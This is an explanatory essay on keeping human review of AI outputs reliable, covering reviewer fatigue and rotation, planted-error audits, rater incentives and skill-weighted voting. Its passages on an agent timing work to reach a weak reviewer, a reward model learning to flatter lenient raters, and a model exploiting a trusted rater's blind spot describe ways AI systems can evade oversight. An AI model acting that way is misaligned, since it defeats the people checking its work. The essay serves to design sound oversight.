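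Moving a reviewer from one agent to another may not prevent habituation. Yu and colleagues separately analyzed reviewers who had worked with more than one agent. These reviewers' approval rates rose by 9.8 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Cognition's Devin. The rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points, but that figure came from only ten reviewers. If habituation caused the increases, people were getting used to AI-written code in general, and a useful rotation would move them to other work for a while. But the groups were small, and improvements in all three agents could have produced the same pattern.

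*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that companies using agents adopt rotation policies and provide training in recognising fatigue. Rotation is a reasonable proposal for AI review, but neither paper measures its effect.

How rotation affects review depends on who takes over. Suppose an expert on a project catches 90% of faults when fresh and 75% after months of uneventful approvals, while a stand-in who hardly knows the project catches 65%. Rotation would make review worse, even though the expert has become much less careful. Two experts who take turns would avoid the problem, but the second would have to be trained.

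Rotation can also let an agent choose its reviewer, which random assignment prevents. If the ten reviewers each take one day in a fixed order, the weak one is on duty every tenth day. An agent that submits at random times still gets 17% of its faulty outputs through, but one that can hold back its work until the weak reviewer's day gets 80% through. The developer should therefore keep the order unpredictable, or rotate people in and out of a pool and still assign each output to one of them at random.

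### Twenty planted errors

A developer can identify weak reviewers with an audit that includes gold items, but not with random assignment or rotation. In a review pool, gold items are often seeded errors, meaning faults the developer has planted in ordinary-looking work.

Suppose an audit has 20 seeded errors and a pass mark of 17. If each error is equally likely to be caught, independently of the others, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average passes about 1.6% of the time. A reviewer who averages 90% would typically catch 18, but still fails about 13% of the time by chance. The table shows how these results change with the pass mark.

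| Pass mark out of 20 | Reviewer who catches 60% passes | Reviewer who catches 80% passes | Reviewer who catches 90% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.6% | 80.4% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 5.1% | 63.0% | 4.3% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 41.1% | 13.3% |
| 18 | 0.4% | 20.6% | 32.3% |

A 13% chance of failing a good reviewer becomes a serious problem when most reviewers are good. In a pool with nine reviewers who are 90% accurate and one who is 60% accurate, an audit with a pass mark of 17 fails about 1.2 of the good reviewers on average and almost always fails the poor one, so more than half of those who fail are good reviewers. If the developer repeats the audit every month, each good reviewer has an 82% chance of failing at least once in a year.

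A second audit greatly reduces the risk of acting against a good reviewer. If the developer acts only when a reviewer fails twice in a row, a good reviewer has a 1.8% chance of failing both audits, while the poor reviewer still has a 97% chance. A longer audit would also work. With 100 seeded errors and a pass mark of 78, failing a good reviewer and passing the poor one would each happen less than once in 1,000 audits.

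Planting errors to test reviewers takes time, and so does reviewing them. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to judge 1,000 outputs to see 20 planted errors, and 5,000 to see 100. By then, the reviewer's habits may have changed. The developer must also make sure a planted error never takes effect if a reviewer approves it, which is easy for a written answer and harder for a command that an agent is about to run.

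Long runs of approvals take less effort to monitor, and Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect them. A long run is only a weak sign of a problem by itself, because careful reviewers produce them too. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of sound work will approve any given 20 outputs in a row 57% of the time.

### Paying people to pass

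Raters who know that part of their work is a test may try harder, particularly if their pay depends on the result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a company and a rater. The company cannot see the rater's effort, *θ* (theta). In one version, *θ* is the probability that the rater judges an item properly instead of answering at random. The company estimates *θ* from the rater's answers to *n* golden questions (gold items). It pays a basic wage, plus a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

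The rater chooses *θ* to maximise:

expected benefit from pay − cost of effort

If effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong test result would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, *n*. But the rater can respond to a more accurate test by doing just enough to pass. Suppose the company checks 1,000 answers and pays the bonus if at least 85% are correct. A rater with 88% accuracy will earn it more than 99% of the time, so someone capable of 95% has little financial reason to do better than 88%.

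To get more effort, the company can move the pass mark closer to the standard it wants, but then luck matters again for raters who meet that standard. Liu and colleagues prove that, even with the best contract of this kind, the uncertainty in the bonus falls only in proportion to:

1 / √(*n* × ln *n*)

By this rule, going from 20 golden questions to 80 would reduce it by a little under 60%. The company's loss, compared with an ideal in which it could control raters' effort directly, shrinks at least as fast. These results assume that raters dislike risk, know how the bonus works and find each increase in effort harder than the last. A rater who takes pride in the work may do better than the model predicts.

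Paying raters for each correct answer removes the sharp pass mark. In the model, the company's loss then falls faster, in proportion to 1/*n*. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in a pass mark because it gives the company clearer control over raters' effort.

They conclude that the answer to a good golden question should be certain, because a rater who disagrees on a doubtful question may have thought about it carefully. The question should also look like ordinary work, so that raters treat both the same way. To find such questions, they pick the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then check them. On most of six datasets, people's recorded choices agreed with the reward model on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

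Liu and colleagues tried this with 90 paid raters, who each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were tests, and raters got a bonus for answering both correctly. For half the raters, the tests looked like any other comparison. For the rest, the same two comparisons included an instruction to pick a particular answer.

Raters who passed the disguised tests were right on 92.2% of the other comparisons, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the obvious tests, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised tests separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but that difference is small for groups of 45 people. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work, because everyone could earn it.

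### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that many countries require the system. At many airports, officers whose catch rate is below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. At the European airport they studied, officers caught an average of 88% of the projected threats.

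The images may also help officers catch real threats, because they make threats less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this idea with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. In one block, a T appeared on 10% of 250 screens and the students got no feedback. In another, half the students also got 50 extra screens with a T, scattered through the block, and learned after each one where the T was. The rest got a separate batch of 50 screens halfway through, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra screens, and they rarely reported a T that wasn't there.

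A later experiment in the same paper used two targets, the letters T and O. The more often a letter appeared on the extra screens, the more those screens helped people find it on the ordinary ones. Eye tracking suggested that the extra screens drew people's eyes towards shapes like the letter they had been seeing, without making them inspect more of the screen or accept weaker evidence. Feedback did not seem to be essential to this benefit.

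If code review works the same way, planting many faults of one kind would train reviewers to notice that kind but help them little with others. A developer would have to vary the planted errors and update them as the model's real faults changed. Extra screens also made up a large share of the first experiment, one in six. At that rate, reviewers would spend a sixth of their time on planted errors.

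### Can reviewers recognise the test?

Airport officers say they can sometimes tell a projected threat from a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 images containing projected threats. The officers judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into baggage.

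Recognisable tests make poor reviewers look better. Suppose 34% of seeded errors look artificial, and a reviewer catches all of those but only 60% of the realistic ones. The reviewer's measured catch rate rises from 60% to about 74%, and the chance of passing the 20-item audit rises from 1.6% to about 19%. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that officers might start to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

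They argue that the system still serves its purpose, because officers found two-thirds of the images realistic. An airport could also improve its results by projecting fewer threats onto loose items. For written work and code, a developer can ask experienced reviewers to guess which items are planted, and discard any that they identify more often than chance. Raters can also tell each other which items are planted. Liu and colleagues cite research on this kind of collusion and recommend using a few dozen gold questions, or up to a hundred, because a small set is easier to exploit. Retiring old questions would also make the set harder to exploit.

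### Are planted errors too easy?

Even a realistic seeded error may be much easier to find than the faults a model produces, because people plant errors they can think of, while training tends to leave a model with faults that people overlook. A reviewer could therefore pass every audit and still miss most of the model's important faults.

Liu and colleagues' first rule, to pick the questions on which a reward model is most confident, makes this worse for skilled work because it favours clear cases. Clear cases help catch inattentive raters but do little to identify those who can find a subtle fault. A developer who wants to measure skill needs hard questions with certain answers. Seeding can provide these, because the person who planted an error knows it is there even if no reviewer would notice it.

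The best faults for testing reviewers are based on real ones. A developer can collect faults that reviewers missed and somebody discovered later, then put similar ones into new work. This leaves out faults that nobody has discovered. Experts can look for those by rechecking a random sample of approved outputs. If 2% of outputs are faulty and reviewers miss 17% of those, experts would have to recheck more than 5,000 approved outputs to expect to find 20 missed faults. The experts would also have to be better at finding such faults than the original reviewers.

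A high score on seeded errors is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer catches a model's own faults. A low score is more informative, because someone who misses plain errors will probably miss subtle ones too. So an audit can identify weak reviewers even when it can't establish how good the others are.

### Who should answer for a missed error?

Many misses have causes other than personal failings, even though audits score each person. Data workers report having too little time and training, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to do it well. Firing people who fail audits would leave those conditions in place for their replacements.

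Suppose ten reviewers each see ten seeded errors in the first hour of a shift and ten in the last. Together they catch 90 of the 100 early errors and 60 of the 100 late ones. The average reviewer scores 15 out of 20 and fails an audit with a pass mark of 17, although all ten may be good reviewers when fresh. Shortening the shift would help the developer more than retraining the reviewers.

To tell whether missed errors are due to the reviewer or the working conditions, the developer has to record when each seeded error appeared, who missed it, how long the queue was and how much time the reviewer had. If one person misses errors that colleagues catch under the same conditions, training or a change of duties makes sense. If nearly everyone does worse when the queue is long, the developer should change the queue. The cause also matters when setting pay, because a bonus for catching seeded errors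 may encourage an inattentive rater but would only cut the income of one whose employer allows too little time to read.

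## Weighting raters by demonstrated skill

Once an audit has shown which raters miss the most faults, a developer can keep everyone's verdicts but give more weight to the better raters. If raters make their mistakes independently, a simple formula gives the best weights. The Rasch adjustment, by contrast, corrects only for harsh or generous scoring.

Take raters who decide whether an output is faulty. If a rater is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that rater's vote is:

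*w* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The developer adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln(9), or about 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(1.5), or about 0.405. One 90% rater therefore outvotes five 60% raters, whose weights add up to 2.03, but loses to six.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. A proof in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows where the logarithm comes from. When raters split into two camps, one is right and the other is wrong. Multiplying the odds that each member is right gives a product for each camp, and the camp with the larger product is more likely to be right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. In the example, the odds are 9 for the lone rater and 1.5⁵, or about 7.6,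 for the other five, so the lone rater is right only 54% of the time when they split this way.

With equal votes and a coin toss to settle ties, this group of six reaches the right verdict 77% of the time. With the best weights, it does so 90% of the time, because the best rater's vote outweighs the other five combined and decides every verdict.

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that a negative weight amounts to reversing the rater's vote.

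The formula assumes that a rater is equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs, which makes it dangerous for review. The lax reviewer described at the start approved 80% of faulty outputs, but his overall accuracy of 84% would give him a weight of 1.66, three-quarters of the weight given to a rater with 90% accuracy. Because he approves nearly everything, his approval should have a weight of only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. His rejections should count heavily, since he never rejected a sound output. A developer should therefore measure each rater's errors on faulty and sound outputs separately, and give approvals and rejections separate weights.

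The formula also assumes that faulty and sound outputs are equally common. If only 2% of outputs are faulty, the odds start at 49 to 1 in favour of a sound one, so rejections need a combined weight of more than ln(49), or about 3.9, to make a fault more likely than not. Two raters who are each 90% accurate have a combined weight of 4.4, so both would have to reject the output. A developer who cares more about missed faults than needless rejections would stop the output on weaker evidence.

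### Estimating skill without an answer key

Gold items are the most direct way to measure skill, but a short test produces erratic weights. On a 20-item test, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect score, which would give an infinite weight, while a score of 17 would give a weight of 1.73. Rough weights can still help. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* adds random errors to the weights and concludes that the noisy weights can still correct for almost any mix of incompetent voters.

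Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any right answers. They had patient records in mind, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

1. Guess the right answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
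2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out how often each rater calls a faulty output faulty and a sound one sound.
3. Use those rates to work out the probability that each item is faulty. This combines how common faults are with how likely each rater would be to give the verdict they gave if the item were faulty, or if it were sound.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting an item that is 70% likely to be faulty as seven-tenths of a faulty item. Stop when the numbers settle.

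Suppose three raters judge 100 outputs, half of them faulty. They all agree on 50. Rater A disagrees with the other two on 10 outputs, B on 20 and C on 20. For simplicity, assume that each rater is as accurate on faulty outputs as on sound ones.

Measured against the majority, A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 80% of the time. On the 10 outputs where A disagrees with both, B and C look more likely to be right, by odds of 16 (4 × 4) to 9. But the procedure now treats those outputs as uncertain, which lowers B's and C's estimated accuracy more than A's. By the fourth round, A looks more likely to be right on them. The estimates settle at about 95% for A and 72% for B and C, and the procedure then accepts A's rating on all 10.

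Weighting raters by skill can overrule the majority because B and C each agree with A on 70 outputs but with each other on only 60. If the raters' errors are independent, the best explanation is that A is the most accurate.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared this procedure with a simpler rule that a working price-statistics system had used. Under the simpler rule, every rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted verdict, up to a maximum of 2, and loses 0.1 for disagreeing. The test used 12 simulated raters, five of them expert, five mediocre and two usually wrong.

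Dawid and Skene's procedure recovered the right labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The simpler rule did no better than a majority vote when each item had three votes, and only about two points better when each had seven. Under this rule, the weight of anyone who agrees with the verdict more than half the time drifts up to the maximum, so experts and mediocre raters typically ended with the same weight of 2. Beskorovainyi recommends Dawid and Skene's procedure or log-odds weights instead.

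### Raters who choose between two answers

For preference data, the statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate parameter, *β* (beta), for each rater:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

Here *β* measures how closely a rater's choices follow the underlying reward, *r*. If answer A's reward is one point higher than answer B's, a rater with a *β* of 2 chooses A 88% of the time. The figure is 73% for a *β* of 1, 55% for 0.2, 50% for zero and 27% for −1.

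When two answers are about equally good, one choice by a rater with a *β* of 2 provides as much statistical information about the answers' rewards as 100 choices by a rater with a *β* of 0.2. Some methods in the survey use these differences in *β* to decide which raters to ask. In a real pool of raters, this could send most of the work to a few people and tire them out.

A developer has to estimate the rewards and the raters' parameters together. The data don't determine their scale, because doubling every *β* and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) fixes the scale by building a known component into *β*. Much like Dawid and Skene's method, it then alternates between improving the reward estimates with the raters' parameters held fixed and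 improving the parameter estimates with the rewards held fixed.

Their model predicts *β* from information about the rater, such as age or gender. This lets a developer estimate the skill of people who have rated very little, but background may be a poor guide. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, compared six traits of PRISM raters, including age, education and fluency in English, with how they used the 0–100 scale. Only gender was reliably associated with scale use, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' baseline scores. Raj studied scale use rather than skill, but the results are a reason to estimate skill from a person's own ratings where possible.

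### Two methods that train on weighted labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate raters' skill while training a language model on their labels. Their method assumes that each rater either answers as the model would or guesses:

P(label) = *β* × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − *β*)/*K*

*K* is the number of possible labels, and *β* now runs from zero for a rater who always guesses to one for a perfect expert. Training adjusts the model and every rater's *β* at the same time. Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several raters per item, but REALM can work with one, because the model has learned from other people's labels on similar items and its prediction can be compared with the rater's label.

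Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks. They used labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM raised a model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. It made almost no difference on another dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, as we would expect if REALM helps by telling good raters from bad ones.

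In simulations, the researchers knew each rater's true accuracy. On tasks with three to five options, REALM gave raters who were right 90% of the time a *β* between 0.81 and 0.99. On a two-option task, it gave them only 0.28 to 0.44, although the formula implies that the right value is 0.8. With two options, someone who guesses is right half the time, so guessing and skill are harder to tell apart. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because approving or rejecting an output and choosing between two answers are both two-option tasks.

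REALM ranked the simulated raters correctly on the two-option task and produced a more accurate model than training on all labels equally. But with one good rater and nine who were right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 43.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably partly because the lowest skill level REALM can assign is guessing, so it cannot represent someone who is usually wrong. The researchers also tested only small models, with at most 780 million parameters.

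Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapted Dawid and Skene's procedure to preferences and added "tie" as a third verdict. They discarded comparisons that the procedure classified as ties, and gave less weight in training to those that reliable raters disagreed on. One of their datasets had 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. When they used this dataset to train a Llama model with direct preference optimisation, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, 32 of 36 scores rose and four fell slightly.

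Most of the benefit came from the new estimates of which answer was better. When Huang and colleagues used ordinary vote counts and kept only the extra weight on agreement, the win rate was 42.5%, lower than with no correction. The procedure also raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%. Many of these were probably ambiguous, but they could include cases where one rater noticed a fault that the others missed. Like REALM, the method assumes that every item has a true answer, so it would treat a consistent minority as unreliable where raters disagree about values.

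The raters with the lowest skill scores in this dataset were mostly people who had labelled very little. A developer can avoid penalising them by moving uncertain scores towards the pool's average, as Raj does with estimates of how people use a rating scale:

estimate = *ω* × own score + (1 − *ω*) × pool average, where *ω* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *V*)

*τ*² (tau squared) measures how much raters truly differ, and *V* is the uncertainty in one rater's score. Suppose raters average 80% on gold items, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in their true accuracy. A rater who gets 10 out of 20 right would have an estimated accuracy of about 67%, while one who gets 100 out of 200 right would have an estimate of about 53%. On PRISM, fitting each rater's scale separately reduced Raj's prediction error by 7.0%, and moving the estimates towards the average increased the reduction to 8.6%.

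### Does weighting stop a model from targeting weak raters?

In the earlier flattery example, the reward model learned to give flattery a lead of 2.9 when the prompt contained a cue that an easily pleased rater was judging.

Giving those raters less weight may not remove flattery's lead. If nobody else judged such prompts, those raters' choices are the only direct evidence about how to answer them, and flattery still leads 95 to 5 when each choice counts a fifth as much. To correct for this, the reward model would have to rely on what it had learned from other prompts.

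Weighting works much better if other raters judge some of the same prompts. Suppose the stricter raters, who choose flattery 20% of the time, provide half the ratings on prompts with the cue. With equal weights, flattery wins 57.5% of the comparisons and leads by 0.3. With weights of 0.41 for the easily pleased raters and 2.20 for the stricter ones, flattery trails by about 0.8. For weighting to protect against targeted exploitation, developers therefore also need to assign raters randomly, or at least have strong and weak raters judge enough of the same prompts.

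### Combining people with an AI rater

A developer can also vary a judge's weight from item to item, according to how confident the judge is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. People and an AI rater each decided whether the sentences were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times per sentence. The study used the most common verdict as the AI rater's answer and the share of the 50 verdicts that matched it as the rater's confidence.

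Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority of each sentence's human raters 80.6%, and the AI rater 87.7%. Using the human majority where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict everywhere else, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

Fixed weights would have achieved nothing here, because the AI rater would have won every disagreement. The log-odds formula gives the AI a weight of 1.96 based on its overall accuracy, compared with 1.42 for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. The weights for those sentences would be 0.43 for the AI and 0.91 for people.

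The improvement is about 30 sentences. It might be slightly smaller on new material, because the researchers chose a confidence threshold that worked well on these same sentences. The AI rater was wrong on about 125 sentences where its confidence was high, and the combined method would never show those to a person. They account for about three-fifths of the combined method's remaining errors.

Showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised the combined accuracy of the people and the AI to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping. The best weights change as people learn, so a developer would have to keep measuring how much the people and the AI each contribute.

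### When agreement passes for skill

Any method that estimates skill without an answer key can end up measuring agreement instead of accuracy. Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time and B is right 70% of the time, while C always gives the same verdict as B, perhaps because both paste in answers from the same chatbot. Given enough items, Dawid and Skene's procedure would estimate B's and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at only 66%, which is the share of items on which A agrees with the other two.

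Ghiasvand and colleagues found a similar failure in simulations with one good rater and two bad ones. On four-option science questions, a model trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's procedure was right 19.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With no correction, it was right 44.9% of the time.

REALM did better, but it relies on the model's estimate of the right answer. Raters who share the model's mistakes could therefore get more weight, which would reinforce those mistakes. Beskorovainyi warns of the same feedback loop when a trained model's votes are counted alongside people's, and suggests limiting the weight of the model's votes and reserving some items for people alone. The study did not test either remedy.

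Scoring raters against a poor standard can even reverse their ranking. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. A judge who is right 80% of the time would agree with a 90% expert 74% of the time and with a 60% expert 56% of the time, so the judge ranks them correctly. But on a set of tricky questions where the judge is right only 40% of the time, the judge would agree with the better expert 42% of the time and the worse one 48%, so the worse expert looks better. OpenAI's uneasy GPT-4o testers might have lost influence this way if OpenAI had scored them against its user trial.

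Gold items from outside the pool are the best remedy, as long as some contain faults that most raters miss. A developer can also combine them with Dawid and Skene's procedure by fixing the known answers in every round and estimating the rest.

Even accurate skill scores don't correct for mistakes that raters share. A rater who is 70% accurate has a weight of 0.85, so three raters who all copy the same 70% accurate chatbot have a combined weight of 2.54 and outvote an independent rater who is 90% accurate. Raters who repeatedly make the same mistakes as each other on gold items should share roughly one person's weight.

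### Good at one subject, poor at another

A developer who gives each rater a single skill score also assumes that a rater who is good at one subject is good at others. Suppose all six raters in the group, including the 90% rater, are right 60% of the time on security questions. With equal votes, the group would be right about 68% of the time on those questions, but with the weights from its ordinary work, it still follows the 90% rater alone and is right only 60% of the time. The same problem arises if a rater's accuracy falls late in a shift and the developer measured it in the morning.

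Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a fixed parameter for each rater misses such differences, and describe models that let it vary with the type of prompt. Ghiasvand and colleagues similarly extended REALM to give each rater a separate score for each task. In one simulation, each of three raters was reliable on a different task and nearly useless on the other two, so removing any of them would have left one task without a reliable rater. With separate scores, the largest model was right 61.4% of the time across the three tasks, compared with 54.9% when training ignored who had given each label.

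Scoring raters separately on each subject requires more data. With ten subjects and 20 gold items per subject, each rater has to answer 200 items. A sensible compromise is to start from the rater's overall score and move towards a subject score as the rater answers more gold items in that subject, using Raj's formula for combining a rater's own data with the pool's average. Subjects can also be too broad, since a rater may be good at most medical questions but poor at those about children's doses.

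### One rater who decides everything

The weights that made the group of six more accurate also gave one rater complete control. If that rater has a blind spot, the other five can't make up for it. Suppose the best rater always misses a rare kind of fault that the others each catch 60% of the time. Every such fault gets through with the best weights, compared with about 49% with equal votes.

If weighting lets one rater decide every case, a model trained on the group's verdicts would need only that rater's approval. The model would not have to identify the rater in each prompt, and any answer that exploits the rater's blind spot would be approved every time. Weighting can therefore remove many weak links but make the most trusted rater a new one.

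Capping a rater's weight limits this. The table shows the effect of capping the best rater's weight while leaving the others at 0.41. Overall accuracy excludes the blind spot, on the assumption that such faults are rare.

| Best rater's weight | Overall accuracy | Blind-spot faults approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 (no cap) | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1.50 | 89.9% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 85.5% | 66% |
| 0.41 (equal votes) | 76.9% | 49% |

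A cap of 1.50 lets the other five raters overrule the best rater when they are unanimous. This barely reduces accuracy, but it stops few of the blind-spot faults. A cap of 1.00 lets four of the five overrule the best rater, which stops a third of those faults and lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The right cap depends on how much harm the faults do and how likely a model is to find them.

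Caps work badly if nearly everyone reaches them, as happened under the rule that Beskorovainyi tested. With log-odds weights, only the most accurate raters would reach a well-chosen cap. A developer can also record every case in which weighting reverses a simple majority, and ask an outside expert to recheck a sample. If the majority was right in many of those cases, the trusted rater's weight is too high, at least on that kind of question.
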